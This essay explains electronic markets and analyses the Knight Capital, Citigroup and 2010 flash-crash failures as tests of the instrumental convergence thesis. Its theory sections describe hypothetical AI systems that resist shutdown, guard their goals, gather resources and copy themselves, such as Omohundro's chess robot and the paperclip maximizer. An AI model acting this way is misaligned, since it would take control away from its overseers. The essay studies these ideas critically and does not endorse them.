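# What algorithmic trading failures show about optimizers that exploit their environment

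## Electronic markets and the claim being tested

Algorithmic trading is the use of computer programs to decide what to buy or sell in a financial market, when, and at what price. Kirilenko and Lo (2013), in *Moore's Law versus Murphy's Law*, trace it to 1952, when the economist Harry Markowitz worked out how an investor should divide money among risky assets. His formula calculates the best holdings from the investor's tolerance for risk, the assets' expected returns and how those returns vary together. The difference between those holdings and what the investor already owns is a list of trades, which a machine can carry out as well as a person can. Cheap computing then made algorithmic trading common, and related programs now set prices for petrol stations and other sellers.

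Since 2008, some researchers who worry about advanced AI have argued that a capable machine would try to gather resources and avoid shutdown almost regardless of the goal its builders gave it. This claim is called instrumental convergence, and the argument for it is mostly theoretical. These researchers have a reason to study the history of trading programs, which have acted for decades with real money and little supervision, and some of which have done a lot of damage. Whether that damage has anything to do with instrumental convergence depends on how markets work and what exactly the claim says.

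### What happens when an order arrives

More than half of the world's financial markets match buyers and sellers through a limit order book, according to *Limit order books* (Gould, Porter and colleagues, 2010). The book lists the unfilled buy and sell orders at each price. A trader who wants to buy sends an order stating a quantity and the highest price they will pay. If someone in the book is willing to sell at that price, the two trade at once, and the arriving order counts as a market order. Otherwise, it joins the book as a limit order and stays there until a seller accepts its price or the buyer cancels it. The highest price that any waiting buyer will pay is the bid, the lowest that any waiting seller will accept is the offer (or ask), and the gap between them is the spread. The mid price is halfway between the bid and the offer, and is what people usually mean by "the" price.

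Gould and colleagues give an example in which the best bid is $1.50 and the best offer is $1.53. Buyers are waiting for two units at $1.50, one at $1.49 and some more at $1.48. A trader then sells four units in a single order. Two sell at $1.50, one at $1.49 and the last at $1.48, so the trader collects $5.97 instead of the $6.00 that four units would bring at the best price. The best remaining bid is $1.48, so the mid price has fallen by a cent, though nobody has learned anything new about what the asset is worth. A change in price caused by a trade itself is called price impact.

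The table shows what other orders would do to the same book, each arriving on its own.

| Arriving order | Bid | Offer | Mid price | Spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $1.50 | $1.53 | $1.515 | $0.03 |
| Sell 4 units at $1.47 or better | $1.48 | $1.53 | $1.505 | $0.05 |
| Buy 5 units at $1.55 or better | $1.50 | $1.55 | $1.525 | $0.05 |
| Buy 3 units at $1.51 or better | $1.51 | $1.53 | $1.52 | $0.02 |
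| Buy 3 units at $1.48 or better | $1.50 | $1.53 | $1.515 | $0.03 |

A trader can move a price without trading. The order to buy three units at $1.51 finds no seller, since the cheapest one wants $1.53, but it raises the mid price by half a cent. *The price impact of order book events* (2009) reports measurements from real markets in which limit orders move prices much as market orders do, though somewhat less, and cancelling a buy order removes some of the upward pressure.

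For large trades the size of the effect is surprisingly regular. Sato and Kanazawa (2024), in *Does the square-root price impact law belong to the strict universal scalings?*, had records of every trading account on the Tokyo Stock Exchange from 2012 to 2019. Big traders tend to split a large order into many small ones, so Sato and Kanazawa added up each unbroken run of purchases or sales by the same trader and measured how far the price moved over the run. On average the movement followed

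impact = *c* × *σ* × √(*Q* / *V*)

where *Q* is the total amount traded, *V* is the stock's daily volume, *σ* is its daily volatility (roughly, the size of a normal day's price move) and *c* is a constant that averaged about 0.84. By that rule, a trader who sells 1% of a day's volume pushes the price down by about 8% of a normal day's move, and one who sells four times as much pushes it down twice as far. The square root held across 2,299 sets of stock data. The average exponent was 0.489, or 0.500 after Sato and Kanazawa corrected for a small bias in their method.

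Price impact makes a market an awkward place to use an optimizer. A trading program changes the prices it reads by trading on them, whereas a weather forecast has no effect on the weather. If the program's profit depends on those prices, it can affect its own score by moving them, whether or not it is right about the asset.

### Who is on the other side

A market order needs an existing offer in the book to trade against. Often that offer comes from a market maker, a trader who continuously offers both to buy and to sell, and earns the gap between the two prices. In the example above, a market maker who buys one unit at $1.50 and sells it at $1.53 keeps three cents. According to Gould and colleagues, the gap compensates the market maker for the risks of getting stuck with a holding that nobody wants and of trading with someone better informed. In older markets a handful of large dealers did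 this job and everyone else had to accept their prices. In an order book, anyone can post offers and can stop at any time.

High-frequency traders are firms whose programs trade within fractions of a second and hold positions only briefly. Only some of them are market makers. American law does not define high-frequency trading precisely, according to the Congressional Research Service's *High-Frequency Trading* (2014). Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) defines a *high-frequency algorithmic trading technique* as one that uses equipment to cut delay (such as a server next to the exchange's own), involves no human intervention in individual orders, and produces a high rate of messages over the day.

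People have left this part of the market altogether. In his speech *Monsters in the deep?* (2024), Jonathan Hall, a former trader who now sits on the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, recalls lining up several possible trades before an economic data release and then rushing to click on the right one. He adds that no sensible human now expects to make money that way.

### Three kinds of program

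The FCA's entry for *algorithmic trading* covers any trading in which an algorithm automatically sets details of an order, such as its timing, price or size, with limited or no human intervention. The law therefore groups together programs that have little in common. They fall into three quite different kinds according to where their behaviour came from, which is what matters for explaining a failure.

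Some programs follow fixed rules that people wrote. A simple one might sell 1,000 shares a minute until the holding is gone, and stop if the price drops 2%. Such a program can surprise its author in situations the author didn't foresee, but it can't come up with a new tactic. Markowitz's formula is a borderline case. It is an optimizer because it searches for the best answer, but it searches only among possible portfolios and takes the expected returns as given, so it can't find a way to move prices.

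Other programs use reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions and repeats those that earn more reward. The designer chooses the reward, such as profit at the end of the day, and the permitted actions. Training finds the tactics, which can include ones no person had thought of.

Much of what traders call machine learning is not reinforcement learning. Hall distinguishes reinforcement learning from supervised learning, in which a program learns to predict and training reduces the gap between its predictions and the truth. In 2023, the Dutch financial regulator, the AFM, examined four large firms that trade with their own money. The AFM's *Proprietary traders make large-scale use of machine learning in trading algorithms* puts the share of their algorithms that relied on machine learning at 80% to 100%, at least for liquid, standardised products such as futures and shares. The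 models predicted prices, mostly from the state of the order book, and the algorithms that used them could take only a limited set of actions. The AFM did not come across any reinforcement learning. That may have changed. The AFM's *AI in the Dutch asset management sector* (2026), which surveyed 323 institutions, found that they used AI to predict prices and for "optimising trading strategies", which may or may not involve reinforcement learning.

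Language-model agents are the newest kind. A language model is a program trained on a vast amount of text to produce more text, and an agent is a language model that can use tools, in this case a trading account. The user states a goal in ordinary words, and the model works out which trades would meet it. In June 2026 the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase began letting assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude trade and pay from a customer's account, within limits the customer sets (The News International, *Your AI agent can now trade your money*, 2026). By the end of September the broker Robinhood was offering trading agents to millions of users, who can choose between models from OpenAI and Anthropic (Roberts, *Robinhood just rolled out trading agents to millions*, 2026).

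It's harder to say where these agents' behaviour comes from. It could come from the user's instruction, the developer's training, or anything else the model reads. Even the training objective is unclear. Developers often adjust a model by having people compare its answers and rewarding the kind they prefer. Hall notes that this avoids the difficulty of writing down a reward function, but produces one that nobody knows.

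### The claim

The argument for instrumental convergence starts with *The Basic AI Drives* (2007), which the computer scientist Steve Omohundro presented at a conference in March 2008. He argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design would have certain drives, by which he meant "tendencies which will be present unless explicitly counteracted".

His example in the talk, which he later published as *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), is a robot whose only goal is to play chess and which takes whatever actions are most likely to achieve that goal. If someone switches it off, it plays no more chess, so it will rate any action that leads to being switched off as very bad and act to prevent it. More computing power would improve its play, so it will try to get more. *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013) adds that it will also try to get money to pay for chess books and tutors. If someone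 gave the robot a different goal, it would play less chess, so it will protect the goal it has.

These steps apply equally to goals other than chess, and Omohundro said it made no difference whether the machine ran on neural networks or on logic. Omohundro (2016), in *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence*, extended the reasoning to companies, committees and bacteria. He made exceptions for a few "perverse" goals, such as turning oneself off.

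Omohundro's argument draws partly on economics. Suppose an agent prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago, and Chicago to Memphis. It will travel in circles, using up its resources, and anyone who notices can charge it for every leg of the trip. Competitors therefore have a reason to look for such inconsistencies, and agents that want to keep their money have a reason to remove them. Omohundro concluded that economic competition pushes agents towards behaving like consistent maximizers. On that reasoning, a financial market should be one of the better places to look for the drives he described.

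The philosopher Nick Bostrom named the claim and stated it more carefully in *The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012). He wrote that some intermediate goals would raise an agent's chance of success "for a wide range of final goals and a wide range of situations", so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. He listed five: self-preservation, keeping one's final goals intact, cognitive enhancement, better technology, and acquiring resources. He was wary of the word "drive" because most people file a tax return to avoid trouble that would interfere with nearly everything else they want, but nobody would say they have a drive to file one.

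Bostrom qualified the thesis in ways that popular versions tend to omit. Self-preservation follows only if the goal extends some way into the future, and a program that can copy itself may have little reason to preserve any one copy. An agent with access to good advice may not need to become smarter. An agent that competes with others of similar power, as traders normally do, may not find it worthwhile to gather resources. The agent must also be intelligent enough to notice that the intermediate goal would help. The thesis predicts what an agent's actions will be for, but not which actions it will take. Philosophers, including Gallow in *Instrumental Convergence?*, have since examined how much of the thesis survives a formal treatment.

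The condition about final goals matters most for trading programs. Instrumental convergence is a claim about agents that have different final goals and end up seeking the same means. If ten programs all maximize profit and all find the same trick, they share a single final goal, so they show only that the trick is profitable.

The thesis is harder to test on trading programs because money, a resource it predicts almost any agent will seek, is their final goal. It would be striking if a chess robot began to collect money, since money is only a means to its goal. A trading program collects money because its designers told it to, so its profits are not evidence for or against the thesis. Better evidence would be a program seeking things that its designers did not ask for and that would also help with other goals, such as more computing power, wider access to the market, or freedom from interference.

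### Duller explanations

Most automated systems that cause harm do so for less interesting reasons. Hall divides the failures of AI models into model failure, where the model doesn't do what it was asked, and model misspecification, where it does but the request turns out to have been a mistake.

A malfunction occurs when a system does not do what its designers told it to do. The cause can be an error in the code, a fault in the installation or a bad input. Hall's example is an experiment in which researchers changed the pixels of a panda photograph too slightly for a person to notice, and an image classifier labeled the altered photograph a gibbon with extremely high confidence.

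In a misspecification, the system does what it was told, but the objective or the rules leave out something its designers or the public care about. *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) collects around 60 examples from AI research. In one, researchers wanted a simulated robot arm to stack a red Lego block on a blue one, and rewarded it for the height of the red block's bottom face. The arm turned the red block upside down, which raised that face without stacking the blocks. Krakovna and colleagues stress that the fault lay in the task, not the learning algorithm. A better algorithm would only have become better at finding such loopholes.

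"Its designers or the public" covers two different situations. The Lego researchers didn't get what they wanted, but a trading firm might get exactly what it wanted while harming everyone else. Hall contrasts individual traders' aim of maximizing their return with the common good of a stable, efficient market. An objective can suit the firm and still be misspecified for the rest of the market.

A brittle system works in ordinary conditions and fails when conditions change. Hall's example is Long-Term Capital Management, a hedge fund with Nobel laureates among its founders, which nearly collapsed in the financial crises of 1997 and 1998. Its risk calculations left out data from earlier periods of violent price swings, such as 1987. Whole markets can be brittle too. The US Securities and Exchange Commission's *Staff Report on Algorithmic Trading in U.S. Capital Markets* (2020) credits algorithms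 with improving many measures of market quality in normal conditions, but cites studies in which some types made periods of unusual stress worse.

These explanations can overlap with each other and with instrumental convergence. Hall illustrates misspecification with the paperclip maximizer, an imaginary machine whose owner tells it to produce as many paperclips as possible. It drains the world's resources and copies itself so that nobody can turn it off. The goal is misspecified, but acquiring resources and avoiding shutdown are convergent means, and a machine with some other badly chosen goal would have the same reasons to pursue them. Because misspecification concerns the system's goal and convergence concerns how it pursues that goal, a case can easily be an example of the first without being an example of the second.

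### Five questions for every case

Five questions help to tell these explanations apart:

1. Was the system optimizing anything?
2. Did a person or a learning process choose the harmful behaviour?
3. Did the behaviour serve the objective?
4. Would it serve very different objectives too?
5. Did the system resist correction?

The table gives the answers that each explanation would lead one to expect.

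| Question | Malfunction | Misspecification | Brittleness | Instrumental convergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optimizing? | Not necessarily | Not necessarily | Not necessarily | Yes |
| Who or what chose the behaviour? | Nobody | A person or a learning process | Nobody, for the conditions that arose | A learning process, or the system's own search |
| Served the objective? | Usually not | Yes, as written | Not once conditions changed | Yes |
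| Would serve very different objectives? | No | Not necessarily | No | Yes |
| Resisted correction? | No | Not necessarily | No | Likely, if correction threatens the goal and the system can tell |

Asking who chose the behaviour separates human wrongdoing from anything a machine came up with. If a trader writes a program to cheat and the program cheats, the trader was the one looking for a way to make money. The program was only a tool, so the case is not evidence about the aims of machines.

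The records usually don't show whether the behaviour would serve very different objectives, so judging this takes some imagination. One way is to keep the market the same and change the goal. For example, one program might have to sell a large holding for as much as possible, while another has to buy the same shares for as little as possible. A trick that raises the price helps the seller and hurts the buyer, so it is a tactic for one goal. A faster connection to the exchange would help both programs, and so would keeping their access to the market.

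A fast program can do enormous harm before anyone finds out how to shut it off, and an observer may mistake this for resistance to being stopped. A program resists only if it does something that has the effect of keeping it running or hiding what it is doing, and if that helps it towards its objective. Finding no resistance means little if the program had no means of resisting. A program that can only send, change and cancel orders will not copy itself to another computer, whatever its goal.

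## Knight Capital in 2012: retired code that traded for 45 minutes

For about 45 minutes on the morning of 1 August 2012, a program at the American broker Knight Capital bought and sold shares that nobody had asked for, while staff tried to work out what was wrong. The trades cost Knight more than $460 million. The most detailed official account is the SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), the order that settled its case against Knight. The firm accepted the order without admitting or denying the findings.

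Knight handled about a tenth of all trading in American shares. The program that failed was its order router, SMARS. When a customer's order (the "parent") arrived, SMARS sent one or more smaller orders (its "children") to the exchanges until the customer had all the shares they wanted. SMARS carried out trading decisions that someone else had already made and didn't look for profitable trades itself.

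### How the fault got there

SMARS had once included a function called Power Peg. According to *The Knight Capital Disaster*, which draws on insiders' recollections at second or third hand, market makers used it to keep an offer open at a fixed price. Each time someone accepted the offer, Power Peg posted it again. A counter added up the shares traded and ended the child orders once the parent order was complete.

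Knight stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but left the code on its servers. In 2005 its programmers moved the counter to an earlier point in the SMARS code, and nobody tested whether Power Peg still worked. The change left Power Peg unable to stop once started, and it stayed on the servers in that state for the next seven years.

In the summer of 2012 the New York Stock Exchange was preparing a new trading program for small investors' orders, due to open on 1 August. Knight wrote code to let its customers take part. Each order would carry a flag, a yes-or-no setting, to switch on the new code. Knight's programmers reused the flag that had once switched on Power Peg. They meant to delete Power Peg at the same time, so that the flag would switch on only the new code.

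SMARS ran on eight servers. Starting on 27 July, Knight installed the new code on a few of them at a time, and a technician missed one. Knight had no written procedure requiring a second person to check, and nobody noticed. The flag now switched on the new code on seven servers but still switched on Power Peg on the eighth.

Knight had a warning on the morning of 1 August. From about 8:01, an hour and a half before the market opened, one of its internal systems sent 97 emails to a group of staff. The emails referred to SMARS and gave the error as "Power Peg disabled". Knight hadn't designed these emails as alerts, and its staff generally didn't read them.

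### One order on the eighth server

Suppose a customer wants to buy 500 shares, and the router buys them 100 at a time. The table shows what happens on a server with the new code and on the one the technician missed.

| Trades so far | Shares bought | Updated server | Eighth server |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | Sends an order | Sends an order |
| 4 | 400 | Sends another | Sends another |
| 5 | 500 | Stops | Sends another |
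| 6 | 600 | Has stopped | Sends another |
| 18,900 | 1,890,000 | Has stopped | Sends another |

After the fifth trade, the customer has all 500 shares. The updated server stops there, but the eighth server sends a sixth order because Power Peg no longer has a working count of the shares it has bought. Another part of Knight's system recorded that the customers' orders were complete but didn't pass this information to SMARS.

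The faulty code turned 212 customer orders into over 4 million trades in 154 stocks, for more than 397 million shares. That is an average of nearly 19,000 trades per customer order (the last row of the table), and about 1,500 trades a second across the 45 minutes.

### Why it took so long to stop

Senior staff saw the problem as soon as the market opened but didn't know what was causing it. The unwanted shares were piling up in an account Knight used for trades its systems couldn't match to a customer's order. The account also held positions from other sources, which made the new ones hard to trace. It had a $2 million limit, but no automatic control enforced it. Knight's main risk-monitoring tool didn't display account limits or send alerts, and it fell behind when trading was heavy.

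SMARS had no control that compared outgoing orders with incoming ones, although elsewhere in the firm Knight had an automatic shutdown for some of one group's trading strategies. In October 2011, one of Knight's desks had accidentally used test data to quote live prices, which cost nearly $7.5 million. Knight fixed that system but, according to the SEC, didn't ask whether its other systems could also send erroneous orders.

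Silver-Greenberg, Popper and de la Merced reported at the time, in *Why did flawed trade software not trigger a shutdown*, that the stock exchange contacted Knight within minutes of the opening. Knight's staff had to search eight sets of software to find the cause, according to the Bloomberg story summarized in IEEE Spectrum's *New Insights into Knight Capital Trading Snafu*.

In one attempted fix, Knight made the problem worse by uninstalling the new code from the seven servers where it was working correctly. Customers' orders still carried the reused flag, and without the new code, that flag activated Power Peg on those servers too. Removing the new code was a natural thing to try, since it seemed the obvious cause and the old version had run for years without trouble.

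Traders at other firms were amazed that nobody had used a kill switch, a control that cancels a program's orders and cuts off its access to the market. Silver-Greenberg and colleagues found that trading volume on the exchange peaked at 9:58, at six times its recent average, and was nearly back to normal by 10:15. Accounts differ on who stopped the trading. According to a press report quoted on Slashdot, the exchange called Knight several times before deciding to shut the firm off. *The Knight Capital Disaster* describes a decision at 10:15, apparently Knight's own, to stop trading for the day.

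### What it cost

By the end, Knight owned about $3.5 billion of unwanted shares in 80 stocks. In another 74, where the customers had been selling, it was short about $3.15 billion, meaning it had sold shares it didn't own and would have to buy them back.

Knight lost money on these positions largely because of price impact. Its own buying had pushed up many of the stocks, and it then had to sell them for less, according to *Knight Capital Says Trading Glitch Cost It $440 Million* (Popper, 2012). In 37 stocks, Knight accounted for more than half of all trading and the price moved by more than 10%. Wizzard Software, one of the affected stocks, rose above $14 that morning after closing at $3.50 the night before. The exchange reviewed trading in 148 stocks but cancelled trades in only six, according to The Trade, so most of Knight's purchases stood.

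The first estimate of the loss, $440 million, exceeded Knight's revenue for the previous quarter. *Knight Capital's software snag causes big 3Q loss* (Wagner, 2012) reported a final figure of $461.1 million. A group of investors rescued the firm with $400 million in return for stock convertible into a 73% stake. The SEC (2013) fined Knight $12 million in its first case under a rule requiring brokers to control the risks of their market access.

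The SEC thought that either double-checking the installation or having a procedure for acting on the emails could have prevented the incident. Retesting Power Peg in 2005 could have revealed the broken counter. None of these precautions required much work or any understanding of markets.

### Citigroup's $444 billion order

Knight's software did something nobody had told it to do. At Citigroup in London on 2 May 2022, by contrast, a trader gave a working program the wrong instruction. The trader wanted to sell $58 million of European shares to offset the risk of a client's trade, but typed 58 million into the order screen's field for units of a share index instead of the field for dollars. Each unit was worth more than $7,600, so the order came to $444 billion, spread over 349 stocks.

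According to the FCA's *Final Notice* (2024), the trader then checked the total and saw nothing wrong. The data feed that supplied the index price was down, and the software had substituted a price of −1. The field the trader looked at therefore showed −58,000,000, the number the trader expected.

Next came a box with 711 warnings, of which only the first 18 lines were visible without scrolling. Some were hard blocks, which a trader couldn't override. The trader overrode all the others, known as soft blocks, at once without scrolling down. A final box showed the value of what remained, about $196 billion, and the trader clicked OK.

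| Stage | Value |
|---|---|
| Sale the trader intended | $58 million |
| Order the trader entered | $444 billion |
| Stopped by hard blocks on the order screen | $248 billion |
| Rejected on arrival at the trading system | $7 billion |
| Suspended by automatic controls during the selling | $163 billion |
| Still free to sell when the trader cancelled | $24.6 billion |
| Sold | $1.4 billion |

The automatic controls blocked most of the order but let through many times the amount the trader had intended. The selling algorithm also spread its trades over the day, which gave the trader time to cancel.

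A hard block on the total value of an order would have stopped the entire order. Citigroup's New York desk had had one since 2013, but the bank hadn't installed it in London. The hard block on each individual stock was $2 billion, which the FCA considered far too high to be effective. Another control suspended selling in a stock once its price had moved 15%. Citigroup had raised that threshold from 5% at the start of the Covid pandemic, when prices were volatile, and hadn't reviewed it since.

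The people monitoring the trades did worse than the software. The usual monitoring team was on leave, and the desk covering for it didn't escalate 284 alerts about unusually large orders. Its staff were busy calling other desks and checking newswires to learn why the market was falling. A second team's software filtered out nearly all the alerts it should have shown, and that team raised the matter by email 20 minutes after the selling had ended. The trader discovered the mistake after seeing a position of the wrong size, and cancelled the order after several attempts, about 14 minutes after the selling began. An index of European shares had fallen by just over 4%. Citigroup lost $48 million on the trades, and two British regulators fined it about £62 million.

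One of them, the Bank of England's Prudential Regulation Authority, which supervises banks, also described an earlier failure at Citigroup that is closer to Knight's. According to its *Final Notice* (2024), the business asked in January 2021 to have some duplicate risk checks removed. Because of a software bug, removing them also turned off the control that caught repeated orders. In May the system began generating about 600 orders a second for a single stock. An exchange noticed first, because the disabled control was the one that should have alerted Citigroup's own monitors. The system generated 1,066,493 orders before staff stopped it. As with Knight's counter, changing one piece of code had disabled a safeguard in another.

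In the mistaken sale of 2022, by contrast, the selling algorithm worked as designed. The bad input counts as a malfunction if the system includes the whole chain from the trader's screen to the exchange, because that chain should have rejected an absurd order. One could also say that the trader misspecified the task. Either way, a person made the mistake, and the program didn't find a clever way to carry out the order.

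### Answering the five questions

SMARS and Power Peg followed fixed rules and didn't optimize anything. Nobody chose the harmful behaviour, which required the moved counter, the reused flag and the missed server together. The endless unwanted trades lost Knight a large amount of money, so they didn't serve its objective, and it's hard to think of another objective they would serve. The program also did nothing to keep itself running.

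This makes it a malfunction. After 2005, Power Peg would have failed on any order on any day, not just in unusual conditions. *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* (2026), a paper on the security of language-model traders, calls Knight "a robustness failure with no attacker", which might suggest brittleness. Knight's controls were arguably brittle, since they had been adequate only while the router worked correctly.

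The program bought billions of dollars of shares because it was no longer keeping count of the shares it had traded, and it sold nearly as many for the same reason. It spread from one server to eight when staff, trying to fix the problem, uninstalled the code that was keeping it switched off. An outside observer could have mistaken this behavior for resource acquisition and self-preservation, which are both on Bostrom's list of convergent goals.

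## The flash crash of 6 May 2010

Researchers still disagree about what caused the crash of 6 May 2010, whereas investigators traced the failures at Knight and Citigroup to specific code or a specific order. That afternoon American share prices fell by more than 5% in about five minutes, then recovered most of the loss within half an hour. The Dow Jones Industrial Average, an index of 30 large companies, dropped nearly 1,000 points, which briefly erased $1 trillion in market value, according to CNNMoney's *Trading program sparked May 'flash crash'* (2010). Traders now use the term flash crash for any very fast, deep fall in prices that largely reverses within minutes or hours.

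The official account is a joint report by the staffs of the SEC and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates futures. *The Flash Crash*, by Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, quotes the report at length, and the CFTC based part of the report on an early version of their research.

### From 2:32 to 3:08 p.m.

The crash began in the market for the E-mini, a futures contract on the S&P 500 index of large American companies. The seller of a contract owes the buyer $50 for each point the index rises, and the buyer owes the seller $50 for each point it falls. Investors use E-minis to bet on the whole stock market or to protect themselves against a fall. E-minis trade only on CME Group's electronic exchange in Chicago.

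Rumours that Greece would default had made investors nervous, and the S&P 500 had already lost 3% that morning. At 2:32 p.m. New York time, a mutual fund company began selling 75,000 E-minis, worth about $4.1 billion, to offset the risk of shares it owned. The joint report didn't name the company, but journalists identified it as Waddell & Reed. The company used a program to sell the contracts, with a target of 9% of the number traded in the previous minute, "without regard to price or time".

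| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 2:32 | The program starts selling |
| About 2:42 | The steep fall begins |
| 2:45:13 to 2:45:27 | High-frequency traders trade more than 27,000 E-minis but add only about 200 to their holdings |
| 2:45:28 | Buyers' orders for fewer than 1,050 E-minis remain, under 1% of the morning's level, and the exchange pauses trading |
| 2:45:33 | Trading resumes and the E-mini soon starts to recover |
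| 2:49 | Shares in the consulting firm Accenture trade at one cent |
| 2:51 | The program finishes selling |
| 3:08 | The E-mini is nearly back to where it was before the drop |

High-frequency traders and other intermediaries were among the first to buy the contracts the program sold. They didn't want to keep them, and when they found too few long-term buyers, they began selling the contracts to each other. The joint report compared this to a game of hot potato.

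By 2:45:28 the order book was so thin that sales of about 1,100 contracts pushed the E-mini down 12.75 points, over 1%, in half a second. Stop orders, which sell automatically once the price falls to a set level, caused the last six points of the drop in five milliseconds. This triggered the exchange's circuit breaker, which halted trading for five seconds if a chain of stop orders was about to move the E-mini more than six points. During the pause, traders could enter and cancel orders but not trade. Buyers came back, and an auction set the new opening price.

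Some individual shares, including Procter & Gamble, 3M and Accenture, kept falling after the E-mini had begun to recover, according to a note by CME Group. The New York Stock Exchange had its own safeguard, which interrupted automatic trading in a share that was moving too fast, but orders went to other exchanges that traded the same shares. A pause probably worked better for the E-mini because sellers had nowhere else to take their orders.

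Accenture fell from $39.98 to one cent in about three minutes and was back at $39.51 a minute later. Some market makers had to keep quotes in the order book even when they didn't want to trade, so they posted absurd ones, such as a bid of one cent. When all the serious bids had gone, the next order to sell traded against the absurd one, though nobody had decided that Accenture was worth a cent. Buy orders also traded against absurd offers to sell, and someone paid almost $100,000 for a share of Apple.

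Between 2:40 and 3:00, more than 20,000 trades in over 300 securities took place at prices at least 60% away from their earlier levels. Many were small investors' orders. The exchanges cancelled nearly 21,000 trades as erroneous, according to PLANSPONSOR's *Regulators Release Flash Crash Probe Report*. They used 60% as the cutoff, so a sale at 59% below the earlier price was not cancelled.

### How the program's selling could feed itself

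Selling a fixed share of volume is a common way to limit price impact, since a busy market can usually absorb more selling. If 10,000 contracts trade in one minute, the program sells 900 in the next. If volume rises to 50,000 contracts, the program sells 4,500.

Selling five times as much makes sense if the extra 40,000 contracts went to investors who meant to keep them. It makes much less sense if high-frequency traders were passing the same few thousand contracts around, because the number of willing owners hasn't changed. The program's sales also give these traders more contracts to pass around, which raises volume again.

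A simple calculation shows how strong this loop can get. Suppose everyone else trades a steady 10,000 contracts a minute, and each contract the program sells changes hands *m* times within the minute, counting the first sale. If volume settles down at all, it settles at

volume = 10,000 / (1 − 0.09*m*)

| Times each contract changes hands | Contracts traded per minute | Program's sales per minute |
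|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10,989 | 989 |
| 5 | 18,182 | 1,636 |
| 10 | 100,000 | 9,000 |
| 12 | Keeps growing | Keeps growing |

Although the numbers are invented and real traders would behave less regularly, the example shows that the program's rule is fairly harmless by itself. When each contract changes hands only once, the program's own sales raise its selling rate by about a tenth. The loop becomes dangerous when other programs resell the contracts the program sells. Once each contract changes hands more than about 11 times a minute, volume never settles.

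Either a price limit or a minimum time for the whole sale would have broken the loop. The sale took about 20 minutes. In the months before, traders had taken five and six hours to carry out two orders of similar size, according to *Large Bets and Stock Market Crashes* (Kyle and Obizhaeva, 2023).

### Whether one order could have done it

CME Group (2010) defended the seller on the day the joint report came out. The seller's 75,000 contracts were only 1.3% of the E-minis traded on 6 May. In the worst three and a half minutes, the seller accounted for less than 5% of all sales. More than half of its selling came after prices had started to rise.

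CME Group was also defending its own market, which it said had "functioned properly" all day, but its last point is a good one. According to the joint report, the program sold about 35,000 contracts by 2:45, which left 40,000 for the next six minutes. It therefore sold about two and a half times as fast during the recovery as during the fall. Whatever kept the market from absorbing those sales at 2:45 had largely gone away by 2:50.

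The 5% figure is weaker evidence because total volume includes sales between high-frequency traders, which don't reduce the number of contracts that need a long-term owner. The program also based its orders on the previous minute's volume, so its share was bound to shrink whenever volume jumped.

Kirilenko and colleagues had records of every trade in the main E-mini contract by more than 15,000 accounts, and they picked out the accounts that ended each day having mostly bought or mostly sold. Between 2:32 and the pause, the sellers in this group sold about 34,000 more contracts than the buyers bought. The program sold about 35,000 in the same period. Without the program, the imbalance would have almost disappeared if everyone else had traded as they did, but they might have traded differently.

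By the usual formulas, an imbalance of that size still shouldn't move such a large market by 5%. Kyle and Obizhaeva compare several. The "conventional" estimate assumes that selling 1% of the market's total value lowers its price by 1%. Their own formula, fitted to about 400,000 orders in American shares, predicts larger effects in very active markets. The table also applies the square-root rule, which Sato and Kanazawa tested in Tokyo, to Kyle and Obizhaeva's volume and volatility figures.

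| Method | Predicted fall |
|---|---|
| Conventional estimate | 0.03% |
| Square-root rule | About 0.1% |
| Kyle and Obizhaeva, normal selling speed | 0.61% |
| Kyle and Obizhaeva, 15 times normal speed | About 9% |
| Actual fall in the E-mini, 2:40 to 2:45 | 5.12% |

The last prediction comes from a theory in which the temporary part of price impact rises in proportion to the speed of selling. When other traders see very fast selling, they suspect that bad news is coming and lower their prices at once. When no news arrives, prices rebound, even if the selling continues. This fits what happened after 2:45 fairly well. Kyle and Obizhaeva call their discussion of such factors speculative, and the predictions are inconclusive because they range from about an eighth of the real fall to nearly twice its size, but they suggest that the speed of the order mattered more than its size.

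### What the high-frequency traders did

Many people blamed high-frequency traders for pulling out of the market during the crash. Kirilenko and colleagues tested a version of this claim. They identified accounts that bought and sold all day while holding little, and classified the 16 most active as high-frequency traders. These 16 accounts did about 34% of E-mini trading on the three days before the crash and 29% on the day itself.

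The researchers compared the change in these accounts' holdings each second with the change in price over that second and the previous 20. This relationship was no different while prices were falling during the crash. Only one of about two dozen coefficients changed significantly, roughly what chance would produce. The slower market makers' pattern did change.

The fast traders apparently traded as usual, but this does not absolve them of responsibility for the crash. On the three normal days, they made about 34% of all sales that took an existing bid from the book, but 55% of such sales among the last 100 contracts traded before the best bid fell. They were good at noticing that a price was about to drop and selling to the last buyers who hadn't noticed. New buyers soon arrive on a normal day, but few did on 6 May. Shortly before the pause, as prices fell sharply, the fast traders sold about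 2,000 contracts they had bought earlier.

The 16 accounts together never held more than about 4,000 contracts, and the other market makers never held more than 1,500. The two groups could not have come close to absorbing a sale of 75,000, even if all of them had stayed in the market and traded responsibly.

The study covers completed trades but not orders that traders posted and then cancelled, so it can't show how many offers the fast traders withdrew. The nearly empty order book at 2:45:28 means that some traders had stopped offering to buy.

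### Broken links between markets

The price of E-minis should stay in line with the prices of the shares in the S&P 500, because traders profit from any gap. SPY is a fund that holds those shares and trades on the stock exchanges. If the E-mini becomes cheaper than SPY, a trader can buy E-minis, sell SPY and keep the difference. Such arbitrage spreads a large sale, and the damage from it, across both markets. Kirilenko and colleagues found that a group of traders that probably included many arbitrageurs bought most of the 34,000 surplus contracts. Those who sold shares at the same time passed the selling pressure on to the stock market.

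Menkveld and Yueshen (2019), in *The Flash Crash: A Cautionary Tale About Highly Fragmented Markets*, argue that arbitrage then broke down, which left the fund selling only to traders already in the E-mini market. Yueshen's summary for a general audience, INSEAD Knowledge's *Warning Tremors Before a Flash Crash*, reports that prices for the same shares had drifted apart across exchanges before the crash, and that the first shares to show this were the first to crash. At the worst point, a trader could have bought E-minis for over 1% less than SPY buyers were offering, but nobody closed the gap. Menkveld and Yueshen estimate that the fund, though suspected of contributing to the crash, itself lost between $98.6 million and $229.8 million because of the bad prices.

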